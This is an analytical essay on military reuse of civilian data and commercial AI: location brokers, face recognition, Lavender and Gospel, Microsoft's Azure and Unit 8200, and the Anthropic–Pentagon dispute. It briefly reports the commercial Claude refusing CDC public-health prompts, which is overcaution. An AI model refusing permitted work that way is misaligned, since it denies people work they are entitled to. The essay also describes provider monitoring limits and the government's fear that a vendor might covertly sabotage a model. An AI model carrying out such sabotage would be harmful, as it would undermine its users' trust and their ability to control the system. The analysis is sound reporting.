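| An analyst looks for phones that often stay near A71 | The mechanic meets the owner of phone B20 every Thursday |

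The last row would interest an intelligence officer most, but it is also the easiest to misread because B20 may belong to a customer or a brother-in-law.

According to an FTC complaint, Gravy Analytics, another broker, and its subsidiary Venntel claimed to process more than 17 billion signals a day from around a billion devices. That is about 17 per device per day, enough to work out where someone sleeps and works but probably too few to follow a moving car.

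### What American forces bought

In April 2020 US Special Operations Command paid about $90,600 for a text-analysis tool and extra licences for Locate X, a Babel Street product. Locate X users could draw a shape on a map, see every device recorded inside it and follow one elsewhere. The records did not include names, but a former employee told Cox that the company could "absolutely deanonymize a person". The command said it used the software to support special forces missions overseas.

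X-Mode's lawyers told the office of Senator Ron Wyden that the company sold data from phones in the United States to American military customers through contractors. X-Mode described the work as counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and predicting COVID-19 hotspots.

The Defense Intelligence Agency also used bought location data. It paid another agency to buy the data and stored the data from American phones in a separate database, according to Nextgov's *DIA Skips Warrants for U.S. Phone Location Data* (2021). Its analysts had received permission to search that database five times in two and a half years. That count leaves out searches for phones in other countries, which seem to have been the main use. The New York Times, as excerpted in infoDOCKET's *Intelligence Analysts Use U.S. Smartphone Location Data Without Warrants, Memo Says*, reported that the agency bought the data mostly to investigate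 foreigners abroad.

None of this evidence documents a strike, and Cox wrote that Motherboard knew of no specific operation in which American forces had used app data. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* (2026) quotes Michael Hayden, a former head of the NSA and the CIA, as saying "we kill people based on metadata", apparently referring to certain drone strikes. He was speaking in a debate about records that intelligence agencies had collected themselves. His remark is strong evidence that phone records have been used in targeting, but the role of data from prayer and weather apps remains unknown.

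The change of purpose is easier to establish. People gave Muslim Pro their location to learn when to pray, and the app's privacy policy did not mention X-Mode. Several developers told Cox they had not known that military contractors were buying the data, although the maker of Global Storms was comfortable with X-Mode's practices. Chris Hoofnagle, a privacy scholar at Berkeley, thought that a reasonable user would not expect military uses even after reading the disclosures. Muslim Pro stopped sharing data with X-Mode after the report appeared. Nobody asked the users, so the last of the five questions from the opening section has an unusually clear answer here.

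### The same data and American troops

Companies that sell location data supply more than one side in a conflict. In 2016 a contractor showed officers of the Joint Special Operations Command how to follow phones from American special forces bases to an abandoned cement factory in Syria, reportedly a staging area for American and allied troops. In a letter to the Pentagon, Wyden (2026) and colleagues from both parties described the episode and complained that the department had known of the danger for a decade while encouraging the industry by buying from it.

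The letter came with written answers from US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. The command said it had received "multiple threat reports" of adversaries using commercial location data to "target or surveil" its personnel during the 2026 war with Iran. According to the lawmakers, this was the first official confirmation from an active war zone. *US troops are reportedly being targeted using location data, Pentagon says* (Satter, 2026) reports that the lawmakers' attempts to learn more had failed. The phrase "target or surveil" does not establish whether any missile or drone attack relied on the data.

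Journalists have shown that phones regularly near military bases can be found using only location data and the outlines of the bases, without a list of soldiers. In 2024 a broker gave them a free sample of 3 billion positions from 11 million devices. They found 12,313 devices that seemed to spend time at or near at least 11 military sites in Germany.

Central Command had not banned personal smartphones in the region. It told staff to turn off location functions when they didn't need them, and warned that this does not always disable them fully. On official phones, an administrator had switched off personalised advertising, but users still controlled a related setting.

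### Regulation from 2024 to 2026

In January 2024 the FTC barred X-Mode and its successor Outlogic from selling data about visits to sensitive places such as clinics, places of worship and domestic abuse shelters. It also required them to delete data they had collected unless they obtained consent or made the data harmless. A similar order against Gravy and Venntel became final a year later, and one against Kochava, a broker the agency had sued in 2022, followed in May 2026.

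These orders do much less for people outside the United States. The definitions of sensitive locations in the X-Mode and Kochava orders cover only places "within the United States" (Yale Journal on Regulation, *FTC’s Kochava Settlement Advances Data Privacy Enforcement*). The orders therefore treat a mosque in Ohio as a sensitive location but not one in Yemen. The Kochava order includes military sites, but the same limit excludes the bases in Germany. CDT (2024), an American digital rights group, objected that the proposed X-Mode order also exempted data collected abroad and used for security purposes. The FTC (2025) kept an exception for national security and law enforcement in the Gravy order.

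American courts have limited the government's power to compel companies to hand over personal data, but they have not restricted its purchases of such data. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that the government needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over a week of someone's location history, and in June 2026 it extended the rule to shorter periods. Agencies maintain that the rule does not apply to data they buy. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to close this gap, but the Senate never took it up. A federal framework from the same year promises extra protection for sensitive commercial data but, according to Just Security, lets each agency decide which data is sensitive.

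State laws may matter more, because some restrict the sale itself. Virginia and Connecticut have banned the sale of precise location data with limited exceptions, according to Proskauer's *FTC Remains on the Location Data Beat* (2026). A broker covered by such a ban cannot sell the data to a contractor either, but the bans protect only those states' residents.

### Face recognition and cameras

Face recognition works without an advertising ID because the face is the identifier. A model turns each photograph into a list of numbers, designed so that two pictures of the same person produce similar lists. The software compares a new face with those in a database and returns the closest matches. Some face is always closest, even when the person is not in the database, so the operator has to choose how close a match must be before anyone acts on it.

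Clearview AI, an American company, built a facial recognition search tool from billions of photographs copied from websites and social networks, and sold it mainly to police forces. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, it offered the service to Kyiv for free. Reuters reported in March that Ukraine's defence ministry had begun using it, and that the suggested uses included checking people at checkpoints, identifying the dead and reuniting families. The Washington Post counted more than 8,600 searches in the first 50 days of the war. Ukrainian volunteers had used the results to tell 582 Russian families that a relative was dead, sometimes with photographs of the body. By late 2023, according to Time, more than 1,500 Ukrainian officials had access and had identified over 230,000 Russian soldiers and officials.

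People had posted the photographs in that database for friends, Clearview used them to build a tool for police, and an army at war then adopted the tool. The reported uses concern people who were dead, captured or under investigation. None of these accounts describes a strike on someone the software had identified, and most of the early searches could not have led to one.

According to the New York Times in March 2024, Israeli military intelligence first used face recognition in Gaza to look for the hostages whom Hamas had taken on 7 October 2023, and within a few weeks extended it to anyone with suspected ties to Hamas or other armed groups. The software came from Corsight, an Israeli company. When officers found that it worked poorly on grainy images, they also used Google Photos, a consumer product for sorting family pictures. They uploaded pictures of known people and searched for them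 in other footage. Google said that the product does not identify unknown people.

In November 2023, soldiers at a checkpoint picked out the Palestinian poet Mosab Abu Toha as he walked south with his family. They interrogated him for two days and then released him. Israeli officers told the newspaper that the technology had wrongly marked some civilians as wanted militants. Its documented use is therefore to detain people, sometimes by mistake. Questioning can reveal an error made at a checkpoint, as it eventually did in his case.

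City cameras are mostly an example of potential military use. Belgrade's Safe City project, which the authorities introduced for public safety and traffic, has more than 1,000 cameras that can recognise faces and licence plates. Privacy International's *How Data Drives the Militarisation of Tech* treats the project as civilian infrastructure lent to the military, but describes only an ability to support police and national security operations. It gives no example of military use, so Belgrade is a case of dual use.

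The evidence is better for ordinary surveillance cameras. In January 2024 Ukraine's security service said it had shut down two in Kyiv that Russia had hacked to watch air defences and adjust its strikes. One had been installed to monitor the parking area of a block of flats. Privacy International reports that Israel's cyber agency has urged people to disconnect home security cameras for fear that Iran was using them to aim missiles. Both claims come from governments at war, which seldom publish their proof, but both again involve an outsider gaining access to cameras without the consent of the people who installed them.

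### Lavender and Gospel

Israel developed Lavender and Gospel for war, so neither system is an example of mission creep, though their use of data may be. Gospel recommends buildings and other structures to attack, and the Israeli military has publicly acknowledged it. Aviv Kochavi, who led the military until early 2023, said the military had once produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, while the machine produced 100 in a day.

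The main account of Lavender, a system that rates people, is an April 2024 article by the journalist Yuval Abraham in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, based on the testimony of six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said the system used surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents to give almost every person a score from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of belonging to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. It learned from the records of known members and looked for others who resembled them. Sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months, among other things, raised a person's score. At one stage the system marked up to 37,000 people. Another program, called Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a marked man entered his family's home.

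The officers said that staff had checked a few hundred of the marked people by hand about two weeks into the war and found that 90% were connected to Hamas. After that, they said, commanders approved wide use of the list, and the person reviewing each name often spent about 20 seconds on it, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. If the 90% held for the whole list, the arithmetic would be:

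- wrongly marked: 0.10 × 37,000 = 3,700 people
- everyone in Gaza who was not a militant: about 2.26 million
- share of them wrongly marked: 3,700 ÷ 2,260,000 ≈ 0.16%, or one in 600

Because the system rates everybody, it would still put thousands of innocent people on the list if it were wrong about only one in 600. The figure may also overstate its accuracy, because the officers measured a connection to Hamas, which ran Gaza's government as well as an armed wing. One of them said that a looser definition brought in police and civil defence workers. Under the law of armed conflict, belonging to a group's civil administration doesn't make someone a lawful target.

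The Israeli military rejected the account, saying that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, denied that it was a list of people approved for attack, and said that analysts must examine every target independently. The claim that it does not use such an AI system is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture that the Guardian later found on video. The speaker, the head of data science and AI at Israel's signals intelligence unit, Unit 8200, described ranking people by their resemblance to known militants during the 2021 fighting. He also stressed that people made the decisions.

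The two sides may be describing the same software. They disagree most about how much work an analyst did after a name appeared, and no one has published a test, a log or an order that would settle this. The consistent accounts of six officers are substantial evidence of how some units worked in the first weeks, but much weaker evidence about the whole war.

Israeli intelligence intercepted the call records and group memberships that people in Gaza produced by using their phones. It had a military purpose from the moment it copied them, and nobody in Gaza had accepted a narrower one. The officers describe a change in how the stored material was used, from following suspects to scoring a population. The public accounts don't establish which administrative records were used. Israel controls the Palestinian population registry, which would be an obvious way to connect a man to a family home,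 but its use here is an inference. Privacy International's *Blurring the Line*, citing the Guardian, reports that Israeli military intelligence has also trained a language model similar to ChatGPT on intercepted Palestinian communications. Some of the intercepted calls were stored on Microsoft's commercial cloud.

### Payrolls, refugee registers and food aid

Administrative databases can change hands in a day. When the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, they seized devices and records that the previous government and its allies had left behind. The Intercept reported that these included American handheld HIIDE scanners, which soldiers had used to record irises and fingerprints and check them against a database. The scanners were military equipment, but American forces had also used them to enrol Afghans who worked with the coalition.

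The Afghan payroll system for soldiers and police is closer to mission creep. The government introduced it in 2016 to stop commanders from drawing wages for men who did not exist. MIT Technology Review found that it held about half a million records with at least 40 items each, including the names of relatives and of the village elders who had vouched for a recruit. Honest staff had the most complete records, and those records would have been the most useful to the Taliban after August 2021.

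It is uncertain how far the Taliban have used this biometric data and equipment. In 2022 Human Rights Watch published the testimony of a former commander who said that the Taliban had detained him and scanned his fingerprints and irises to check whether he had served in the military. His account is evidence that they had working equipment and a database to check against. Reprisal killings of former soldiers are well documented, but no one has tied a particular killing to a biometric match, and the killers could also have relied on neighbours, local knowledge or paper files. Collecting less data and deleting old records would have reduced the danger in any case. In 2022 German researchers bought a used American scanner on eBay and found the names, photographs and biometrics of 2,632 people still on its memory card.

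The dispute over refugee data has been about passing it to the government the refugees fled. From 2018 the UN refugee agency and Bangladesh jointly registered Rohingya who had escaped the Myanmar army, taking fingerprints and iris scans and issuing a card that refugees needed to receive aid. Human Rights Watch reported in 2021 that Bangladesh had passed information on at least 830,000 of them to Myanmar so that it could assess who might return, and that most of those it interviewed had not understood this. The agency answered that its staff had asked for consent and had made clear that aid did not depend on it. The transfer is documented, but no one has shown that the data has been used in an attack, which refugees have good reason to fear.

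The World Food Programme met the opposite objection in Yemen. It wanted to register recipients' biometrics because it had found that officials in Houthi territory were diverting food. The Houthis refused, calling the scheme a threat to security and sovereignty, and in June 2019 the agency partly suspended deliveries, which affected 850,000 people in the capital. The two sides reached an agreement that August. Privacy and human rights groups had also protested the agency's partnership with Palantir, announced in February 2019. There is no public evidence that aid data from Yemen reached an armed force. But the Houthis also benefited from the lack of a reliable register, so their objection is poor evidence that the danger was real.

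People can't replace a fingerprint as they would a password, and whoever next controls the territory may also control the server where an aid agency stores it. The Red Cross responded with a rule that keeps biometrics on a card held by the recipient.

### The argument of *Mind the Gap*

In all these cases, someone had to obtain a database. Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argue in *Mind the Gap* that commercial foundation models open another route for personal data to enter targeting. Developers train these models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT, on enormous collections of text and images, then adapt them to many tasks. Khlaaf and West work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, and Whittaker runs the messaging service Signal.

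They argue that debates about AI and national security focus on whether models could help someone build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, which distracts from existing uses in intelligence, surveillance and finding targets. The usual remedies are to supervise models trained with very large amounts of computing and to keep the weights secret. In their account, developers train foundation models on personal information that is scraped from the web or bought from brokers and is useful for surveillance and targeting. Outsiders can extract some of it by questioning the model, without access to its weights, and no known method reliably removes it. They conclude that a model on general sale spreads a capability that export rules for data were supposed to contain, including to adversaries.

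They recommend removing personal data from the training of commercial models, extending data export rules to models trained on such data, and keeping military systems separate from commercial ones.

Khlaaf and colleagues have stronger evidence for some steps of their argument than for others. Research on extracting training data is solid, and the American rules they discuss did restrict bulk sales of personal data while leaving out models trained on it. For military use, however, they cite mainly proposals and advertising: a Microsoft pitch to the Pentagon that images generated by OpenAI's DALL-E could help train battlefield software, and a contractor's offer to write targeting reports automatically from public sources. Neither depends on personal data stored in a model. Their examples of actual harm are the systems Lavender, Gospel and Where's Daddy?, which they acknowledge are not foundation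 models. They treat these systems as a precedent for error-prone predictions from personal data.

Just Security reviews studies in which language models identified people from the content and style of their writing. In one, models matched pseudonymous accounts to public LinkedIn profiles. In another, they recognised some participants in interviews from which researchers had removed the identifying details. Older software such as Palantir's needed a shared name or number to join two records, but a language model can sometimes match them without one. An analyst can also use a model to search a collection for people with a particular trait. The Pentagon now has agreements to run several companies' models on its classified networks, where it can apply them to data it holds, possibly including data it has bought.

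This moves the danger from what a model has memorised to what it can do with records that someone gives it. Even if a developer deleted every private person's details from the training data, an analyst could still load three months of phone records and a folder of messages and ask the model to connect them. The deletion would usefully protect people from strangers who ask a chatbot about them, but it would do little against an army that already holds the files.

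Separating military from commercial models has a similar limit. It might protect armed forces against hidden flaws in commercial products, a concern Khlaaf and colleagues emphasize, but it wouldn't protect the people whose data the models use. Israeli intelligence built its own language model from intercepted Palestinian conversations, without needing any commercial customer's information.

A second objection is that a targeter needs to know where someone is now. A model retains only patchy, months-old information from its training, and a data broker can sell fresher records. The adversaries in Central Command's threat reports were exploiting commercial location data, and the command's answers do not mention a foundation model. For now, the sale of personal data therefore looks like the more direct route into targeting, with language models making the purchased records quicker to search and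 easier to link. Language models are also overconfident when they make mistakes, and one study cited by Just Security found that five models overestimated the chance that their answers were correct by 20% to 60%.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the Pentagon already uses models this way on data about people. The Brennan Center's *The Business of Military AI* finds that even basic facts about which systems the department is adopting and how well they work are often hidden from Congress and the public.

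## Commercial cloud services and general AI models in military use

The companies that supply computing and AI models often know little more than the public does about their military use. They sell general services such as storage, computing and language models. A speech-recognition service that transcribes doctors' notes can transcribe intercepted phone calls just as well. The models trained on earthquakes needed new labels before they could grade war damage reliably, but a general service needs no adaptation. Only the customer changes, or what an existing customer does with its account, so the shift to military use may leave no trace outside the customer's own offices.

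The Pentagon openly buys large amounts of commercial cloud and AI services. In 2022 it awarded Google, Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon cloud work worth up to $9 billion, according to the Brennan Center. In July 2025 it hired OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google to build prototype AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) for "a variety of mission areas". Hospitals, schools and relief agencies use the same products, and outsiders learn which uses are prohibited mainly from the provider's usage policy.

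### What a provider can see

A cloud provider knows who pays for an account, which services the account uses, and how much data it stores in each country. The provider normally promises not to look at the data, and a customer can encrypt files before uploading them. The provider can therefore know that a ministry stores thousands of terabytes in the Netherlands without knowing whether the data is tax returns or recorded phone calls.

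A company that runs a language model on its own machines is better placed to monitor how it is used, because it processes every request in readable form. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, checks requests to the commercial version of Claude as they arrive and can sometimes intervene.

Anthropic has much less insight into the government version of Claude. The following details come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, and the government did not dispute them. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, on platforms that belong to Anthropic's partners. A monitor on those platforms gives prompts a risk score but can't block anything, and Anthropic can see neither the scores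 nor the prompts. Anthropic can't alter a model or shut it down after delivery. To change how the model behaves, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and the cloud companies test before anyone uses it. The limits in Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon therefore depend entirely on the Pentagon's promise to follow them.

An episode at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, shows why government customers want separate versions. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts, presumably because a question about a dangerous germ looks much the same whoever asks it. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem.

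A company that publishes an open-weight model loses almost all ability to monitor or control it. The 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, takes up 26 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so it fits on a memory stick. Meta can't see what people do with copies on their own machines.

| How the customer gets the service | What the provider can see | What it can do about misuse |
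|---|---|---|
| Rented cloud account | Who pays, which services run, how much data sits where | Close the account |
| Language model on the provider's machines | The requests and answers as well | Refuse requests or close the account |
| Model delivered to a government platform, such as Claude Gov | Only what the customer reports back | Withhold the next version |
| Downloaded open-weight model | Almost nothing | Sue, if it can identify and reach the user |

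### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was a customer of Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. Dawn's *Microsoft disables services to Israel defense unit after review* (2025) recounts that The Guardian, +972 and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call published a joint investigation in early August 2025 into what the unit kept there. The unit had collected millions of everyday phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Crouse's *Microsoft Restricts Israel Defense Ministry’s Azure Access After Surveillance Report* (2025) reports that it intercepted the calls with its own equipment, stored them in a closed-off part of Azure and analysed the audio with AI.

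The Guardian reported that Microsoft's Dutch data centres held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. That is 57.5 megabytes an hour, about the size of an hour-long uncompressed phone call with each speaker recorded separately. The conversion is sound, but it is based on all the data being phone calls, and the actual share is unknown.

Unnamed intelligence sources told the newspaper that officers had used the calls when preparing air strikes. This is the most direct evidence that a commercial cloud service supported targeting, though it rests on testimony. Microsoft's published findings concern surveillance and do not mention strikes.

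Microsoft's own checks had not found the store. In May 2025 the company said a review had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, but acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers. After the August report, Microsoft (2025) hired the law firm Covington & Burling to conduct a second, formal review. It pointed out that its standard terms prohibit storing data obtained through mass surveillance of civilians.

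On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote that the reviewers had found evidence supporting "elements of The Guardian's reporting". Globes' *Microsoft blocks IDF Unit 8200 from using Azure* quotes two examples, the Israeli defence ministry's consumption of Azure storage in the Netherlands and its use of AI services. Microsoft told the ministry that it would "cease and disable" specified subscriptions. Smith added that the reviewers had not opened the ministry's files and had worked from Microsoft's own business records. Microsoft therefore already held much of the evidence. Billing records can reveal misuse, but apparently only after someone has told the provider which account to check and what to look for.

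The measure was narrow and came late. Amnesty International notes that, by Microsoft's own account, the company still supplies other products to the ministry, including for security and military purposes. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, about seven weeks before the cut-off, and that it planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Microsoft's decision removed some tools and showed that a large provider will enforce its terms against a defence ministry, but it probably did little to stop the surveillance.

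The cloud service, rather than the intercepted calls, was used outside its intended purpose, since Microsoft's terms excluded mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft employees were among those who protested, which suggests that some of the people who built Azure understood its purpose more narrowly than one of its customers did.

### How the companies rewrote their policies

Microsoft enforced a limit that already stood in its terms. Several AI companies were loosening theirs in the same period.

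| Date | Company | Earlier wording | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | OpenAI | Banned "weapons development" and "military and warfare" | Dropped "military and warfare"; kept a ban on using the service to "develop or use weapons" |
| November 2024 | Meta, for Llama | Banned use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage" | Kept the ban but exempted US national security agencies and their contractors |
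| February 2025 | Google | Pledged not to build weapons or technology "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people" | Deleted the pledge; promised "appropriate human oversight" and respect for international law |

None of the three companies consulted its other users about these changes, but the companies differed in how openly they made them. OpenAI said its rewrite was meant to make the policy clearer, and the public learned of the missing words two days later from The Intercept, a news site. This comes close to the unacknowledged change that Koops's definition describes. Google published its new principles and argued that democracies should lead in developing AI. Meta openly announced its exemption and later extended it to American allies in Europe and Asia.

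OpenAI later took back some control. From October 2025, its general policy banned use for "national security or intelligence purposes" without the company's approval. Anthropic, by contrast, had relaxed its terms specifically for defence customers. The California court found that by January 2026 these customers could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection.

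On 9 January 2026, US Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put the words "any lawful use" into every Pentagon contract for AI services. A company that signs such a contract gives up its own restrictions on the department's use of its AI, even if its public policy contains them.

There is less evidence that armed forces have made use of the looser terms, and it comes from contracts and projects. The Brennan Center describes a $100 million Pentagon contest, launched in January 2026, for technology that lets commanders direct swarms of drones. The software company Applied Intuition, which leads one of the successful entries, plans to use an OpenAI model to turn spoken orders into machine-readable instructions. The commander would still choose the target. Whether this counts as using a weapon under OpenAI's terms depends on how the company interprets them.

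### Llama and researchers linked to China's military

On 1 November 2024, three days before Meta announced its exemption, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had built a military tool called ChatBIT from an early 13-billion-parameter version of Llama. Their paper, published that June, had six authors from three institutions, two of which belong to the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's main research body. The researchers fine-tuned the model on about 100,000 records of military dialogue so that it could gather and process intelligence and answer questions. They hoped it would later help with planning, training simulations and command decisions.

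The paper describes an experiment by people who work for an army. It does not establish that any unit adopted ChatBIT, and Reuters could not confirm how capable the tool was. The example set was small compared with the data used to train Meta's original model, so most of the tool's language ability came from Meta's work.

Meta replied that any use by China's army was unauthorised and broke its policy. A licence gives permission on conditions, and if a user breaks them, the permission ends and the owner can sue for breach of contract or copyright infringement. Suing requires a known defendant, a court with power over it, and a judgment that someone will enforce. Meta had identified the defendant, a research institute of the Chinese army, only because the researchers published a paper, and it could not hope for a court with power over the institute or an enforceable judgment against it.

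Meta's old ban on military use restrained American defence contractors more than it restrained China's army, because the contractors have lawyers who read licences and customers whom a lawsuit could embarrass. Meta then exempted the contractors, so the ban now applies mostly to the users it is least able to deter. The Swiss chip maker u-blox had a similar problem with its ban on weapons use, although it could at least stop selling to a distributor. A licence can still help a developer accused of arming a foreign government, because it establishes that the use was unauthorised.

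### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

The most detailed public record of a dispute over such limits concerns Anthropic's Claude. The Pentagon began using it in 2024 "in connection with various military operations", according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). ("Department of War" is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.) After 18 months of vetting, Anthropic received clearance to support top-secret projects, and in July 2025 it won an agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout this period, Anthropic banned the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, and officials raised no security concern about the ban.

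That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, explained by email that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous attacks reliably, and that AI enables surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

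On 3 January 2026, while Anthropic and the Pentagon were still negotiating, American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president, and reportedly used Claude in the operation. No public source establishes what the model did. The Pentagon later complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the Venezuelan raid, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the use, and nobody has identified any step Anthropic took to stop it.

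Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national defence. Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

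On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. The formal designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk followed on 3 March, and the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude. It was the first time the government had applied the designation to an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

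The government's conduct did not fit its description of the danger. The day after the designation, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official whose memo had justified it, wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and according to news reports the National Security Agency was starting to use it.

Less is known about what Anthropic's competitors accepted. Hegseth told Amodei that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and his January memo left them little room to do so in new contracts. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. In an internal memo obtained by the press, Amodei called the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on "safety theater". He was writing about a rival at a low point in his own negotiations,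 so the memo is weak evidence about the contract. The Brennan Center reports that the Pentagon has also certified xAI's model Grok for its classified systems.

### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon had relied on two statutes, and each sent Anthropic to a different court.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, Northern District of California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
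| Danger that the law covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system | A person may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product so as to deny or disrupt its function |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon, by two votes to one |
| Main reason | No basis to suspect covert sabotage; the measures punished protected speech | Bad intent is unnecessary; Anthropic shapes how Claude works and insists on limits |

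In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. The Pentagon had warned in a memo that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of an operation. In court, the government offered no evidence that Anthropic could do this and instead raised a different concern, that the company might secretly "poison" a future version. Lin saw no reason to believe that it would, and noted that the Pentagon could have stopped using Claude through ordinary purchasing rules. Her ruling does not require the Pentagon to use Claude.

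The D.C. Circuit had refused in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed the "risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the legal test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority accepted that Anthropic has no remote off-switch, but the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the Pentagon can't use old versions forever. The majority also held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term, not for its opinions.

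Much depends on the meaning of "manipulate" in the statute. The majority took it to mean skilful control, without implying malice, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, read the word alongside nearby terms such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that it covers only deceptive, subversive acts. Her reading fits the list better. The majority's reading would make almost any software supplier that enforces its licence a potential security risk. But the word "adversary" appears only in the law that Lin applied, so the majority could disagree with Lin's result without contradicting Lin's reading of that law.

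On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse predicts in a Lawfare commentary, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), that the full court will probably agree, because it has overturned panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in mid-November, and the exclusion stands in the meantime.

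### Should a supplier have a veto?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. There is a serious democratic argument behind the accusation, because voters can remove a government but not a company's board. There is also a practical one, because soldiers need to know before an operation whether their tools will work. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, makes the practical argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical technology that stays in the contract and "reserves control over lawful military uses".

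The government's best evidence for this is a meeting on 4 December 2025. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception to one of the two bans. Making a commander wait for a company's consent would give the company something like a veto. But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other part in operational decisions. The word "veto" is also harder to justify because Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon was doing with Claude or stop it.

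A supplier's refusal also amounts to a veto only if the customer has no other supplier. Hegseth said he had many others. If so, Anthropic's refusal would keep Claude out of autonomous weapons without preventing the military from having them. His threat to compel the company under the Defense Production Act suggests that Anthropic was hard to replace, since he would hardly need to force one supplier among many. When fewer companies can build the best models, a supplier's refusal has more effect, and the objection to letting a supplier veto military uses is stronger.

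Anthropic makes a safety argument and a values argument, and its statements mix the two. The safety argument is that the maker has tested the model and knows where it fails, so it should be able to warn a customer against a use the model can't handle. The Pentagon can also test the model and may judge the risk differently, but a refusal on safety grounds resembles a manufacturer declining to certify an aircraft part for a load it wasn't designed to bear. The values argument is that giving up the limits would erode the purpose for which Anthropic's founders set it up. Companies are free to hold or drop such values, as the policy changes of 2024 and 2025 show, so a public that relied on them would depend on whoever ran the company at the time.

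An "any lawful use" clause also leaves a gap, because the government is the first to decide what is lawful. The legal opinion behind the American strikes on boats in the Caribbean is classified, so a company that accepted the clause could not check whether a use like that complied with it. Supporters of the clause can answer that courts and Congress can correct the government's reading of the law, but neither had stopped the boat strikes by December 2026.

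Neither ruling required Anthropic to supply Claude or the Pentagon to buy it. They differ on what the government may do to a company that refuses its demands. Under Lin's ruling, the Pentagon may switch suppliers but may not punish the company for arguing its case in public. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, a supplier's openly stated limit on use can be enough for the government to officially find that the supplier endangers national security. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same finding.

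The cost of refusing therefore matters as much as the right to refuse. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would have cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, and more than a hundred alarmed business customers contacted it. Microsoft was not declared a security risk when it enforced its terms against a foreign defence ministry. Anthropic's experience is now a clear example of what it can cost a supplier to limit its own government's use of a product, at least until the full appeals court decides whether to hear the case.

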